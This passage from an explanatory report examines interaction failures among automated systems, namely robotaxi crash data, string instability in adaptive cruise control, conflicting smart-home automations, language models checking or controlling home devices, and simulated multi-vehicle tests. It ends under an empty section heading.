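NHTSA's order covers only crashes, so companies don't have to report a standoff. The three cars in Austin could have blocked the street for an hour without any of the companies having to tell the agency. The record therefore omits most of the coordination failures described here. It also omits the delays that stopped robotaxis cause to emergency crews, unless a crash follows.

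### Crashes between automated vehicles

The public data have no simple marker for a crash between two automated vehicles. A field labelled "Crash with" records the type of the other vehicle but not who or what was driving it. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces an entry for a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a car changed lanes into a Waymo travelling at 23 mph. In that entry, the field contains only "Passenger Car", and it would presumably be the same if the other car had been a Tesla robotaxi.

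Researchers can look for more detail in the written narratives, but companies may ask NHTSA to keep them confidential. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that nearly all the narratives contained redactions and some were completely redacted. According to TechSpot, Tesla discloses far less than Waymo.

Matching the reports from two companies is also difficult. NHTSA assigns an identification number that is meant to link reports of the same incident, but Teoh and colleagues say it works separately for each company. They recommend one number for each crash, because a crash can involve more than one automated vehicle. Since June 2025, usually only one company has had to report a shared crash, so there is often no second report to match. This reduces duplication but removes a possible clue that two companies'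 vehicles collided.

*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), the largest published analysis, presents NHTSA's review of 1,493 separate crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. It sorts them by crash type and by what the automated vehicle was doing, but not by whether the other vehicle was automated. In about 60 percent of the crashes that happened with the automated system engaged, the automated vehicle was stopped.

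At least three crashes in the federal data from those four years involved two automated vehicles. Teoh and colleagues mention two minor sideswipes between cars operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, in April and May 2023. Waymo's notes include a single report of a crash between two Waymos, one of them in a parking space. Three crashes would be 0.2 percent of Wiacek's total, but the true share could be higher. Nobody appears to have published a full count, and redacted narratives may make one impossible from public data.

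### Overall crash rates

The recorded harm from these encounters is small. None of the accounts of robotaxis or delivery robots touching each other at low speed includes an injury. Waymo's robotaxis also have fewer crashes overall than human drivers.

Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024. To make the comparison fair, they read the crash narratives and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. They excluded motorways, which driverless Waymos did not use at the time. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent lower than human drivers'.

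| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

The Austin figure depends on only two Waymo crashes, so it is weak evidence about the city where the best-known standoffs later took place. The researchers had to judge which crashes people would report, often from vague descriptions. They found 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries, partly because nearly half the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty. They also caution that the results may not apply to other companies or new locations.

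More recent Waymo data cited by Alvarez also show a safety advantage, with 95 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage but other companies do not, which prevents similar comparisons for them. TechSpot reports, however, that Tesla told investors its Austin robotaxis had covered about 250,000 miles, and it counted four reported crashes. Those cars had human safety monitors on board, and four crashes are too few for a reliable rate.

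### Mixed fleets

A low overall crash rate does not establish that robotaxis are safe around each other, because nearly all the vehicles they have met so far had human drivers. As an invented example, suppose that one in every 1,000 vehicles a robotaxi meets is another robotaxi, and that these meetings are ten times as likely to end in a crash as meetings with human-driven vehicles. The overall crash rate would be only 0.9 percent higher than if all the other vehicles had human drivers, too small a difference to notice. If one in five were a robotaxi, the same extra risk would almost triple the rate.

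Robotaxis are still thinly spread in Austin. 凤凰网 reports that Waymo has about 250 cars there in a service area of 140 square miles, or fewer than two per square mile. If Waymo doubled its fleet within the same area, the number of possible pairs of cars would rise about fourfold, from 31,125 to 124,750. If another company added the 250 cars instead, the total would be the same, but about half the pairs would include one car from each company. Expansion into new areas would spread the cars out and slow the increase in meetings.

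Fleets are growing quickly. Tesla opened its Cybercab service to the public in Austin in September 2026, and Alvarez reports that the company had more than 1,000 robotaxis registered in Texas by late October.

More robotaxis could also make the streets safer. In NHTSA's analysis, the automated vehicle was the one hit from behind in 97 percent of rear-end crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos ran into the back of other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often. Many of these crashes might not happen if the vehicle behind were also a robotaxi as careful as Waymo's. Rear-end crashes account for a large share of the remaining injuries. Of the 142 crashes with a reported injury in Waymo's September 2026 figures, 73 were front-to-rear.

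The effect of mixing fleets therefore depends on whether robotaxis avoid more of these familiar crashes than they add by misjudging each other. Existing data cannot show this, because they do not record how often robotaxis meet or which company's cars are involved. Waymo can look for patterns among its own cars, since its *What to do after a collision* states that a car alerts the support team when it detects a collision. To study encounters between their machines, two companies have to share information, as Waymo and Serve began to do after the collision in West Hollywood.

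## Road experiments with automatic car-following

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a car at a speed the driver has chosen and slows it to keep a gap behind a slower car ahead. In many tests of lines of ACC cars, a small change of speed grew as it passed down the line, even though every car followed the one in front as its maker intended. Researchers have measured this interaction failure most directly, because they can put the cars on a test track, slow the first one by a known amount and record how the others respond.

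### How the controller sets speed

A radar or similar sensor measures the gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap is closing. The driver picks one of a few gap settings, which the controller treats as a time gap, the time the car needs to cover the distance to the car ahead. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), a time gap of 1.2 seconds is 30 m.

Carmakers keep their control programs secret. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, therefore fitted an equation to the recorded behaviour of real cars:

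a = k₁(g − g₀ − Tv) + k₂(u − v)

Here a is the follower's acceleration, v its speed, u the speed of the car ahead, g the gap between them, g₀ the gap at a standstill and T the time gap. The first bracket is the difference between the actual gap and the desired one. The second is negative when the follower is closing in. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car responds to each. In the full version, g and u are up to a second out of date, because collecting and filtering the sensor measurements takes time.

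For one full-size sedan on its shortest setting, k₁ was 0.052 and k₂ was 0.338. If the gap was right but the car ahead was 2 m/s slower, the sedan would brake at about 0.7 m/s², which passengers would barely notice.

A slow response, though, can make a follower slow down more than the car ahead. Suppose the time gap is 1.2 seconds and the car ahead slows by 2 m/s. The follower responds 1.7 seconds later and, for simplicity, slows all at once. By then it has lost 3.4 m of gap (2 × 1.7). At the lower speed it needs only 2.4 m less gap (2 × 1.2), so it is 1 m too close and must drive more slowly than the car ahead for a while to recover that metre. The next car back then has to respond to a larger drop in speed.

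In *openACC. An open database of car-following experiments* (2020), Makridis, Mattas and colleagues estimated response times of at least 1.6 seconds for 11 commercial systems in ordinary driving. The shortest time gaps they measured were mostly between 0.9 and 1.5 seconds.

### String stability

A line of cars is string stable if a speed disturbance does not grow as it passes from one car to the next. Engineers usually check this by supposing that the lead car's speed swings gently up and down, and calculating how far the follower's speed swings in response. The line is string stable if

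|H(jω)| ≤ 1 at every frequency ω

ω is the angular frequency of the swing in radians per second, so one full swing takes 2π/ω seconds. H is the transfer function, which converts the lead car's swing into the follower's. Its value at jω, where j is the square root of −1, is a complex number that gives the size of the follower's swing relative to the lead car's, and its lag. The vertical bars keep only the relative size, called the gain.

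If the gain is 1.2 at one frequency and the lead car's speed dips by 2 m/s at that frequency, the dip is 2.4 m/s at the first follower, 2.9 m/s at the second and about 7.2 m/s at the seventh (2 × 1.2⁷). If the growth continued, the fifteenth follower would have to stop from 30 m/s. The condition covers every frequency because a real disturbance contains many, and the ones that grow come to dominate in a long line.

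A weaker property, local stability, concerns one follower behind a car at constant speed. The follower is locally stable if it settles at the right gap after a disturbance. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, set out the conditions for both. If the equation above has no sensing delay, any positive k₁, k₂ and T give local stability. String stability also requires

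k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

The sedan's time gap was 0.82 seconds, which makes the left side about 0.59. Delay makes the requirement stricter. The sedan's estimated delay was 0.95 seconds, and when the delay is longer than the time gap, no positive values of k₁ and k₂ can make the line of cars stable. An engineer testing the sedan behind a single car moving at a steady speed could still find nothing wrong with it.

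### Tests of 2018 and 2019 cars

Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two makers over more than 1,200 miles. In the two-car tests, the lead car alternated between set speeds or slowed by 6 to 20 mph for five seconds. They then fitted a car-following equation to each car model's data at its shortest and longest gap settings. All 14 combinations were string unstable, meaning that a slowdown can grow as it passes from car to car.

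They checked the result with a line of eight cars. A computer-controlled leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph, followed by seven sedans of the same model on the shortest gap setting. Each braked harder than the one in front. The last fell below 25 mph, where its ACC switched off and the driver had to take over. The drop in speed grew from 6 to 25 mph over seven cars, an average gain of about 1.23 per car. The fitted equation had predicted that the last car would slow only to about 33 mph, so the calculations understated the problem. Since the seven followers were identical, a mismatch between products cannot explain the amplification.

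The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran its own campaigns and published the recordings as the OpenACC dataset. The first three, on Italian motorways and a Swedish test track in 2018 and 2019, used lines of up to five cars, which were also unstable. *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control* (Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues, 2021) describes a fourth, in October 2019, in which ten cars drove at 30 to 60 km/h on two tracks in Hungary. The table shows how much a disturbance typically changed between the first follower and the last. The right-hand column shows how much traffic flow fell as the cars sped up again, in three runs where the leader had slowed from 40 to 20 km/h.

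| Gap setting | Nearly flat track | Hilly track | Fall in flow, vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | More than doubled | Grew most | 407 |
| Medium | Stayed about the same | Not tested | 106 |
| Long | Fell by almost half | Grew, mainly among the first cars | 4 |

On the hilly track, the leader held a steady speed and the slope alone started the disturbances. In one run at 30 km/h with short gaps, the first follower slowed to 26 km/h and the last to almost 10 km/h. A car that is stable on a flat track can therefore be part of an unstable line on an ordinary road.

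AA4CC (2019), a research team at the Czech Technical University, also found string instability in private cars. The team recruited the owners through a public call and had them drive in a line along an airport taxiway.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Korbmacher and colleagues concluded in 2025 that commercial ACC was still not string stable, which they attributed to makers putting comfort and smooth driving first. But the tests of commercial cars they reviewed date from 2021 or earlier. Donà, Mattas and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre reported in *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication* (2024) that current cars might lack even platoon stability, a simpler property that concerns a finite group of cars.

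*Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (Geffen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) uses the OpenACC recordings to compare electric cars with combustion cars. Under ACC, the electric cars drove more smoothly and had over 85 percent fewer critical safety events. However, only 57 of the 326 pairs had a combustion car as the follower, and smoother driving in pairs does not establish that a long line of cars is stable. Ciuffo and colleagues had found no difference in string stability between electric cars and other cars.

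In *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026) fitted a car-following model to recorded journeys of automated and human-driven cars, then simulated traffic with different shares of each. Automated followers were more likely to amplify slow disturbances in most of the conditions examined, and the effect built up when automated cars drove in clusters. At medium and high speeds, automation also let the road carry more traffic, so there was a trade-off between flow and stability.

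No published test from these two years appears to have repeated the kind of manoeuvre that Gunter and colleagues used with a line of current production cars. The finding is firm for the 2018 and 2019 models and probably holds for many newer ones, since the recent simulations agree with it, but a maker could have fixed its controller without outsiders knowing. Systems that also steer can have the same problem. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which seven cars with ACC and lane-centring drove almost 500 km on public roads, and lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable.

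### Human drivers

Human drivers also cause traffic jams when nothing obstructs the road. In a 2008 Japanese experiment, 22 drivers on a circular track began at an even speed and spacing, and small fluctuations in their driving grew into a jam. ACC could therefore be an improvement on human driving even if it is unstable, but Gunter and colleagues left that comparison to later work.

Human drivers did better than automatic systems in most later comparisons. In the Italian motorway tests, Makridis and colleagues found that human drivers absorbed disturbances that ACC amplified. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a line of 25 human-driven cars on a straight road in Hefei, China, in which no stop-and-go wave formed. One possible reason is that drivers look several cars ahead, as Vanderbilt University's *road test proves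 adaptive cruise control can add to traffic jam problem* (2019) points out. Another, suggested by Zhou and colleagues, is that above roughly 24 km/h some drivers leave much longer gaps than a fixed time gap would require, and the spare distance absorbs small changes in speed.

However, their ACC line was simulated with the equation that Gunter and colleagues had fitted to 2018 cars. It used 2.7 to 5 times as much fuel as the human line. In three of the four scenarios, the simulated cars' typical acceleration was 6 to 8 m/s², close to emergency braking, so the fuel figures are unlikely to match real traffic. Korbmacher and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by Jiang, one of Zhou's co-authors, as evidence that human drivers are string unstable.

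The shape of the track may explain part of the disagreement. On a circular track, a disturbance keeps coming back to the same drivers, while on a straight road it passes out of the line after the last car. Ciuffo and colleagues compared people and ACC on the same hilly track and found a smaller difference than Zhou and colleagues did. Human followers used 11 to 17 percent more energy than the lead car, compared with 24 to 29 percent more for ACC set to short gaps. The organisers helped the human drivers by warning them by radio of possible danger ahead.

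### Traffic flow and crash risk

A growing dip in speed wastes time and fuel. The experiments provide only indirect evidence of whether it also injures people, through a measure called time to collision. This is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a car 20 m behind another and closing at 5 m/s has four seconds. Researchers place the boundary between safe and unsafe between 1.5 and 4 seconds.

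String instability reduces the time to collision because each car brakes later and harder than the one in front. On the Swedish track, the lowest time to collision fell from car to car, reaching four seconds at the last of five. Makridis and colleagues still considered this safe but expected a longer line to become dangerous. In the ten-car campaign on the hilly track, the last cars often had less than four seconds and occasionally less than 1.5.

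None of the ten cars crashed, but in several cases a driver or an automatic emergency brake intervened. Ciuffo and colleagues, who were riding in the cars, acknowledge that some of those interventions may have been overcautious. But they doubt that even expert drivers could have avoided a crash if the lead car had braked harder.

Drivers on a motorway may be less alert than drivers on a test track. A sedan whose ACC switches off at 25 mph, as in the eight-car test, returns control to the driver while the traffic ahead is braking. But ACC may also prevent crashes by keeping its distance from cars that an inattentive driver would have hit. None of these experiments measured how many people string instability injures. An estimate would require data on how often lines of ACC cars form on real roads, how they end, and what would have happened if people had been driving.

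### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a longer gap, which drivers can already select. It worked on the flat track but not fully on the hilly one, and it reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. At 100 km/h, a lane of cars 5 m long can carry about 2,600 cars an hour with a time gap of 1.2 seconds and about 1,340 with a gap of 2.5 seconds. Other drivers also cut into long gaps, so the researchers chose the shortest setting on the Italian motorways.

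When Ciuffo and colleagues set only one or two cars in the middle of a short-gap line to the longest gap setting, the whole line used 6 to 10 percent less energy. The cars behind them benefited most, although the line remained unstable.

Carmakers could instead design the controller to respond faster. With a time gap of 1.2 seconds and the sedan's k₁, the stability condition requires k₂ to be at least 0.8, more than twice the sedan's value, even with no sensor delay. The car would then brake at 1.6 m/s² rather than 0.7 m/s² when the car ahead was 2 m/s slower. Passengers would feel many more small corrections, and with less filtering the car would also react to measurement errors. Carmakers have little reason to accept this, because regulators treat ACC as a comfort feature that the driver supervises and set no string stability requirement for it.

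Specially designed controllers can smooth the traffic around them. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment with 21 cars on a circular track, where one automatically controlled car that kept a long time gap greatly reduced the stop-and-go waves. In 2022, researchers put 100 cars into real traffic with a controller trained by trial and error in simulation, and reported smoother flow. Other drivers got much of the benefit, so a buyer has little reason to pay extra for such a controller.

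Vehicle-to-vehicle messages reduce the delay because a car can signal that it is braking before the car behind can detect it. In a 2014 comparison that Korbmacher and colleagues review, four cars were string unstable with ordinary ACC and stable when they exchanged messages. An earlier trial cut the time gap to 0.6 seconds. *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) reports that a four-vehicle line met the string stability criteria by using data from two vehicles ahead.

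Cars that exchange messages still have a limit on how closely they can follow each other. In the simulations in *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026), disturbances still grew at a time gap of 0.2 seconds and stopped growing only above about 0.4 seconds. The larger drawback is that both cars need compatible radios. If one car in five had them and the cars were mixed at random, only one pair in 25 could exchange messages. In the other pairs, the following car would still depend on its own sensors.

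## Studies of connected devices in homes

Researchers studying connected homes first have to work out which devices can affect each other, whereas in tests of cruise control they know in advance which car can affect which. A heater, a window motor and a vacuum cleaner may come from different makers and run on different apps. Most studies therefore begin with the apps and search for combinations that could break a safety rule. Researchers have found many such combinations, but they have much less evidence about how often these occur in occupied homes or whether they hurt anyone.

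### Routes of influence

In *IOTGAZE*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2020) examined 183 apps from the public collection for Samsung's SmartThings platform and identified three ways one app can trigger another.

The simplest kind of interaction is a shared device command, in which one app's command triggers another app. Ozmen and colleagues give the example of an app that turns on the lights when a detector senses smoke and another that locks the door when the lights come on. During a fire, the two apps together would lock the residents in. An analyst can find this interaction by reading the code, because the light appears in both programs.

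Apps can also affect each other through shared software state, which is data on the platform that several apps read or change. SmartThings, for instance, stores a "location mode", such as Home or Away. In one example, motion turns on a light when the mode is Home but a camera when it is Away. An app that sets the wrong mode therefore changes what other apps do without sending a command to any device.

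The remaining route is a physical channel, as when smoke from a toaster sets off an alarm. Gu and colleagues listed nine physical channels and counted the chains of apps that each channel could produce.

| Physical channel | Apps involved | Possible chains |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use | 36 | 134 |
| Light | 29 | 132 |
| Temperature | 18 | 127 |
| Contact, such as a door opening | 20 | 37 |
| Acceleration | 9 | 18 |
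| Smoke | 10 | 17 |
| Motion | 14 | 13 |
| Water leakage | 4 | 5 |
| Humidity | 4 | 3 |

These add up to 486 possible chains through physical channels, about two-thirds of the total. Another 229 run through shared device commands and 16 through the location mode. The researchers found the physical chains by matching words in the apps' descriptions to physical quantities, which shows only that a chain is conceivable. A real lamp may be too dim or too far from the light sensor to trigger anything. The apps also date from 2020 or earlier, so the counts may not describe the rules people use today.

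Gu and colleagues also tried to detect chains as they happen by recording the radio traffic between a SmartThings hub and its devices. The traffic is encrypted, but the size, direction and timing of the packets differ between events, and their program used these differences to identify events with about 98 percent accuracy. It then looked for events that regularly followed each other and compared these sequences with the apps' descriptions. If a leak alarm kept following the start of a humidifier and no app connected the two, the program would report a hidden chain.

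This method needs no access to the apps' code, which is useful when a manufacturer keeps it secret. But it can find a chain only after it has begun to occur. It also relies on the delay between linked events varying no more than the network delay does. A heater may take 10 minutes to warm a room on one day and 30 on another, so the method would probably miss many chains that involve temperature.

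### Checking app code

Most analysers look for chains before the apps run. They begin by reducing each app to a trigger, a condition and a command. For an app that opens a window when the room is above 80°F (27°C) and the air conditioner is off, the trigger is the temperature, the condition is the air conditioner being off, and the command is to open the window.

The analyser then combines the apps into one model, linking them wherever a command from one could trigger another. Each state of the model is a combination of device states, such as "heater on, window open, home empty". Finally, the analyser uses model checking to test the model against safety rules, for example that the windows must be closed when nobody is home. It explores the states that the model can reach and reports the sequence of events that leads to any violation.

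Soteria (Celik and colleagues, 2018) and IoTSan (Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2018) both use model checking. Li, Ban and colleagues write in *From Ideal to Real* (2026) that IoTSan covers sensors and actuators as well as apps. They also describe a study of 267 SmartThings apps that sorted conflicts by whether the apps shared a device, a medium or a global variable, almost the same division that Gu and colleagues used.

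The number of states is the main difficulty. Menezes, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *Knox*, calculate that 30 devices with four settings each have more than 10¹⁸ combinations (4³⁰). The order of commands matters too. If R routines contain k commands each, and each routine runs its own commands in sequence, the commands can mix in

(Rk)! / (k!)ᴿ

different orders. Three routines of three commands have 1,680 possible orders, and seven routines of seven commands have about 7 × 10³⁶.

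Knox, the program that Menezes and colleagues built, checks every combination of points that the routines could have reached, rather than listing the orders. If two routines have given a device conflicting settings, or none has set it, Knox assumes whichever setting would break the safety rule. It therefore misses no violation that its model can represent, but it sometimes raises a false alarm. In small tests where the researchers could check every order, fewer than 4 percent of its reports were false.

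In one example, a rule requires a light to be on whenever the outdoor camera is on. One routine turns on the camera and the porch light at 8 p.m. Another turns off the porch light at 1 a.m., and a third turns off the floodlight after ten minutes without motion. If all three run, the camera may end up recording in the dark.

Programs that compare routines two at a time can miss conflicts of this kind. Menezes and colleagues extended an earlier program, TapChecker, to examine groups of three. It still missed up to 12.2 percent of the conflicts in a test with specially written three-way rules, while Knox missed none.

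Knox's guarantee assumes that devices never fail and that only a command can change a device's state. *SHACR* describes a security camera powered through a smart plug. When an energy-saving rule turns off the plug, the camera shuts off without receiving a command. Knox's model would still show the camera as on unless someone had added the plug to the safety rule.

Knox assumes that any routine can start at any time, so if a rule prohibited opening a window while a heater was on, Knox would report that this might happen. But it doesn't model how a room warms up, so it would give the same warning for a powerful heater beside the temperature sensor and a weak one at the other end of the house.

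### Adding measured physics

IoTSeer, the program that Ozmen and colleagues built in 2022, estimates whether a device's effect is strong enough to trigger another app. It starts with the apps' code, as Soteria does, and then adds an equation for each physical effect. For heat, the equation is

∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²

where T is the temperature, t is time, x is the distance from the heat source, and α is a constant for how fast heat spreads. The equation gives the temperature at the sensor over time. A separate function represents the sensor, which reports an event only when the quantity it measures exceeds a threshold.

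Heating effects from several devices add directly, but sound levels in decibels combine as

L = 10 log₁₀(10^(L₁/10) + 10^(L₂/10) + …)

Suppose three appliances each produce 60 decibels at a sound sensor that triggers at 64. Any two together produce 63.0 decibels, which is too quiet to trigger the sensor, but all three produce 64.8 and trigger it.

General equations cannot account for the power of a particular heater or the effect of the furniture, so IoTSeer needs measurements from the house. The researchers turned on each device for 30 minutes and recorded every sensor. The program then adjusted the strength of each device in its equations until the predictions matched the recordings, and removed any effect that it could not distinguish from background noise. Measuring 14 devices took seven hours.

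IoTSeer writes its safety rules in a logic that includes time. A rule that an alarm must sound within two seconds of smoke reaching a threshold is

□(smoke > th → ◇[0,2] alarm = on)

where □ means "always", th is the threshold, and ◇[0,2] means "at some point in the next two seconds".

Temperatures and start times vary continuously, so there is no finite list of states to explore. IoTSeer instead searches for a counterexample, a technique called falsification. It simulates the house with the apps starting at various times and calculates how close each simulation came to breaking the rule. It uses that result to choose the next set of times, and stops when it finds a violation or reaches the researchers' limit of 100 simulations. A violation found this way is definite within the model, but 100 simulations without one do not prove that the rule always holds.

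### Results from a test house

Ozmen and colleagues tried IoTSeer in a real house with 14 actuators, six sensors and 39 popular apps. It found 16 violations.

| Cause | Violations | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum's motion | 5 | Unlocks a door; turns on a heater, a light and a television; calls the user |
| Waste disposal unit's sound | 3 | Turns on a light and a television; calls the user |
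| Television's sound | 2 | Turns on a light; calls the user |
| Combined sound of air conditioner, washer and dryer | 3 | Turns on a light and a television; calls the user |
| Combined light from a bulb and a television | 1 | Turns off the lights |
| Air conditioner's cooling at night | 1 | Turns on a light |
| Robot vacuum's motion, followed by a heater's warmth | 1 | Turns on a light in an empty house |

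The robot vacuum contributed to six of the 16. One app starts it when the residents leave and the home switches to away mode. As the vacuum crosses the room, it sets off a motion sensor that five other apps rely on to detect a person. One of those apps unlocks the patio door, and another turns on the heater. The heater can then warm the room enough to trigger another app, which turns on a light.

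The vacuum is the only mobile robot in this house, and vacuums are the only mobile robots in SHACR's simulated apartments. A robot that could open doors or carry hot food would add effects that IoTSeer's six channels (temperature, humidity, light, sound, motion and smoke) do not cover. Its distance from each sensor would also change as it moved.

When the researchers repeated the 16 violations with the real devices, all of them occurred. The model's timing was slightly off for slow effects. In one case, it predicted a violation 56 seconds after the heater came on, but the violation took about 65 seconds to occur in the house.

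Ozmen and colleagues calculated that three earlier programs would have found far fewer violations. IoTMon and IoTSafe would each have found two, and iRuler none. IoTMon would also have raised 18 false alarms, including one about the oven, which gives off too little heat to trigger the temperature sensor. IoTSafe, which uses measurements from real devices, would have raised no false alarms.

The comparison overstates how much the physical measurements helped. Fourteen of the 16 violations broke rules that Ozmen and colleagues had written about what each app was for, such as that only a person should set off an app meant to detect people. The earlier programs had no such rules. IoTMon and IoTSafe did as well as IoTSeer on the two violations of more conventional rules. Measurement clearly helped avoid false alarms, but finding many of the extra violations required a better description of what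 the residents wanted.

Nobody knows how many interactions IoTSeer missed in the house. A slower search through a grid of start times found the same 16 interactions, but it used the same equations and rules, so it could have missed the same ones.

The results also depended on where the devices stood. When the researchers moved two sensors and the television, three of the effects that had caused violations disappeared, and two new ones appeared because the sound sensor was now closer to the washer and dryer. IoTSeer predicted these changes correctly. It can estimate distances between devices from radio signal strength, with an average error of about 23 percent in this house, but an error of more than 20 percent would have made it miss the new effect from the washer.

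Most of the 16 violations were nuisances. Fourteen ended with a light or television switching on or off, or a call to the user. The other two unlocked the door and turned on the heater. Since the researchers chose the apps and tested only one house, 16 is not an estimate for a typical home.

### Language models as checkers

Recent studies use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to look for conflicts. *SHACR* tests this approach on 203 rules in 70 simulated apartments. The rules came from public collections and official documentation for SmartThings and Home Assistant, another automation platform. Eighty-eight of them conflicted with at least one other rule.

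Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, identified 42 of the 88 when it received only the text of the rules, and 70 when it also received a map of each apartment showing where the devices were and what they affected. With the map, false alarms rose from 14 to 20 among the 115 harmless rules. Adding three worked examples of conflicts raised the number identified to 62 without the map and 79 with it.

A newer model might do better with the text alone, but the text lacks some of the necessary information. No rule states which plug the camera uses, so a model without a map has to guess.

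With the map but no worked examples, the model found only 16 of 31 conflicts that arose through quantities such as temperature, compared with 34 of 38 direct contradictions between commands. A map can record that a heater affects the room temperature, but the model still has to infer the consequences. IoTSeer had the advantage of measurements from the actual house.

The 43 percent share of rules in conflict is not an estimate for real homes, because the researchers assigned the rules to the apartments and adapted some of them. They also built the maps, which a resident or installer would otherwise have to build and keep up to date.

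### Language models as home controllers

Language models can also control a home's devices directly or write its automation rules. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a set of 1,100 tasks from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, tested 13 models in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score for creating automations, 70.7 percent. With the same setup, it scored 95.3 percent on simple commands.

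The difference matters because a mistaken automation repeats its error every time its trigger occurs, whereas a mistaken command usually acts once. The test catches some side effects, since tasks that change a device's state also require the model to leave unrelated devices alone. It does not check whether a new automation conflicts with those already in the home.

Models also have trouble with timing. In *SimuHome*, Seo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models in a simulator where temperature, humidity, light and air quality change gradually as devices run. The best model, GPT-5.1, succeeded in 86 percent of the tasks with explicit commands but only 56 percent of those that required it to coordinate two appliances, for example so that a dishwasher and a washing machine finished together. It took almost two minutes on average per coordination task. Newer models have since replaced all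 18, so the scores are out of date.

The study's explanation may still apply to newer models. If a direct command is invalid, the simulator returns an error and the model can try again. In more than 40 percent of the successful episodes with explicit commands, models recovered from at least one such error. For a scheduled command, the simulator confirms only that the schedule exists, and the model receives no error if the command later fails. Seo and colleagues designed it this way because real platforms also cannot check future commands in advance.

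When prompted to review its own schedules, GPT-4.1 corrected at most 18.5 percent of its failures in one type of task and none in the two-appliance tasks. When the simulator immediately reported that a scheduled command had failed, the model recovered in 55 to 67 percent of cases. In Leveson's terms, a model that receives no such report is a controller without feedback. A more capable model would make fewer planning mistakes, but it would still need a way to learn that a device had not responded.

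SMH-Bench and SimuHome each put one model in charge of the home. A household might instead have one assistant for heating and another, from a different company, for ventilation. If the first scheduled the heater for 6 a.m. and the second scheduled the windows to open at the same time, both could receive confirmation that their schedules had been created but no warning of the conflict.

People in the home also issue commands. Li and colleagues use a language model to imitate a resident in a simulated home with seven devices. The model receives the time, temperature and humidity and decides which devices to switch on. Another program then checks these choices against ten rules, including one that the heater and air conditioner must never run together. The method adds human decisions that ordinary simulations leave out, but it is useful only if the model behaves like a real resident. The models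 in the study, Vicuna and Llama 2, date from 2023.

### Attackers, accidents and injuries

Gu and colleagues and Ozmen and colleagues assume an attacker, while SHACR's conflicts come from ordinary rules that people write separately.

An attacker can wait for the right conditions, while an accident requires them to coincide by chance. The rules that lock the door when the lights come on would trap residents only during a fire, which is rare but could kill them. The robot vacuum can set off the motion sensor whenever it cleans, so no coincidence is needed. If it runs on a timer while a toddler is at home, an unlocked patio door is dangerous even if no burglar is nearby.

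These studies count broken rules rather than injuries. Calculating an injury rate would require incident reports that list the home's automation rules as well as the device that caused the harm. If a vacuum cleaner set off a heater and the heater burned someone, the incident would look like an ordinary heater accident in a report that named only the heater.

Menezes and colleagues cite a real case from a SmartThings user forum in 2021, in which a failed automation overheated a room to 40°C, a temperature that could seriously harm a baby or a frail person. But if the heater never received the command to turn off, the cause was a component failure or a software error, and no second device needed to interfere.

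They also quote Google's warning that its home routines are "for convenience only, not safety- or security-critical use cases". Samsung advises SmartThings users to avoid connecting devices that could damage property. But a routine written only for convenience can still create a hazard, as the vacuum and the patio door did in the test house.

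## Simulated tests with several automated agents

Researchers can stage thousands of encounters between driverless cars in a simulator without putting anyone at risk. In most tests, driving software controls one car and the surrounding vehicles follow a script. Some newer tests use driving software for every car, and these have exposed collisions and deadlocks that depend on how the cars react to each other.

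### Scripted traffic

*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a collision that a scripted test can miss. An automated car and a scripted car start on paths that bring them close together, and the automated car avoids a collision. When driving software controls both cars, and their starting points and destinations are unchanged, they collide.

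A scripted car moves the same way whatever the automated car does, so the automated car only has to avoid a moving obstacle. When both cars are automated, each changes its plans in response to the other. Suppose an automated car joins a motorway from a ramp as another car approaches in the nearest lane. If the approaching car is scripted to hold a constant speed, the joining car can brake and merge behind it. If both cars run the same software, both might brake to make room, detect that the other is slowing, and speed up into the same gap. MIT's robot Talos had similar encounters at intersections in the 2007 Urban Challenge.

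Scripted traffic also causes many collisions that reveal little about the car under test. In *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*, Huai, Chen and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0, Baidu's open-source driving software. They first put one Apollo car among scripted vehicles that ignored it. In 240 hours of testing, they found 1,109 scenarios with a collision. The scripted vehicle was solely to blame in all of them, and in 1,097 it hit the Apollo car from behind.

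### Copies of the same driver

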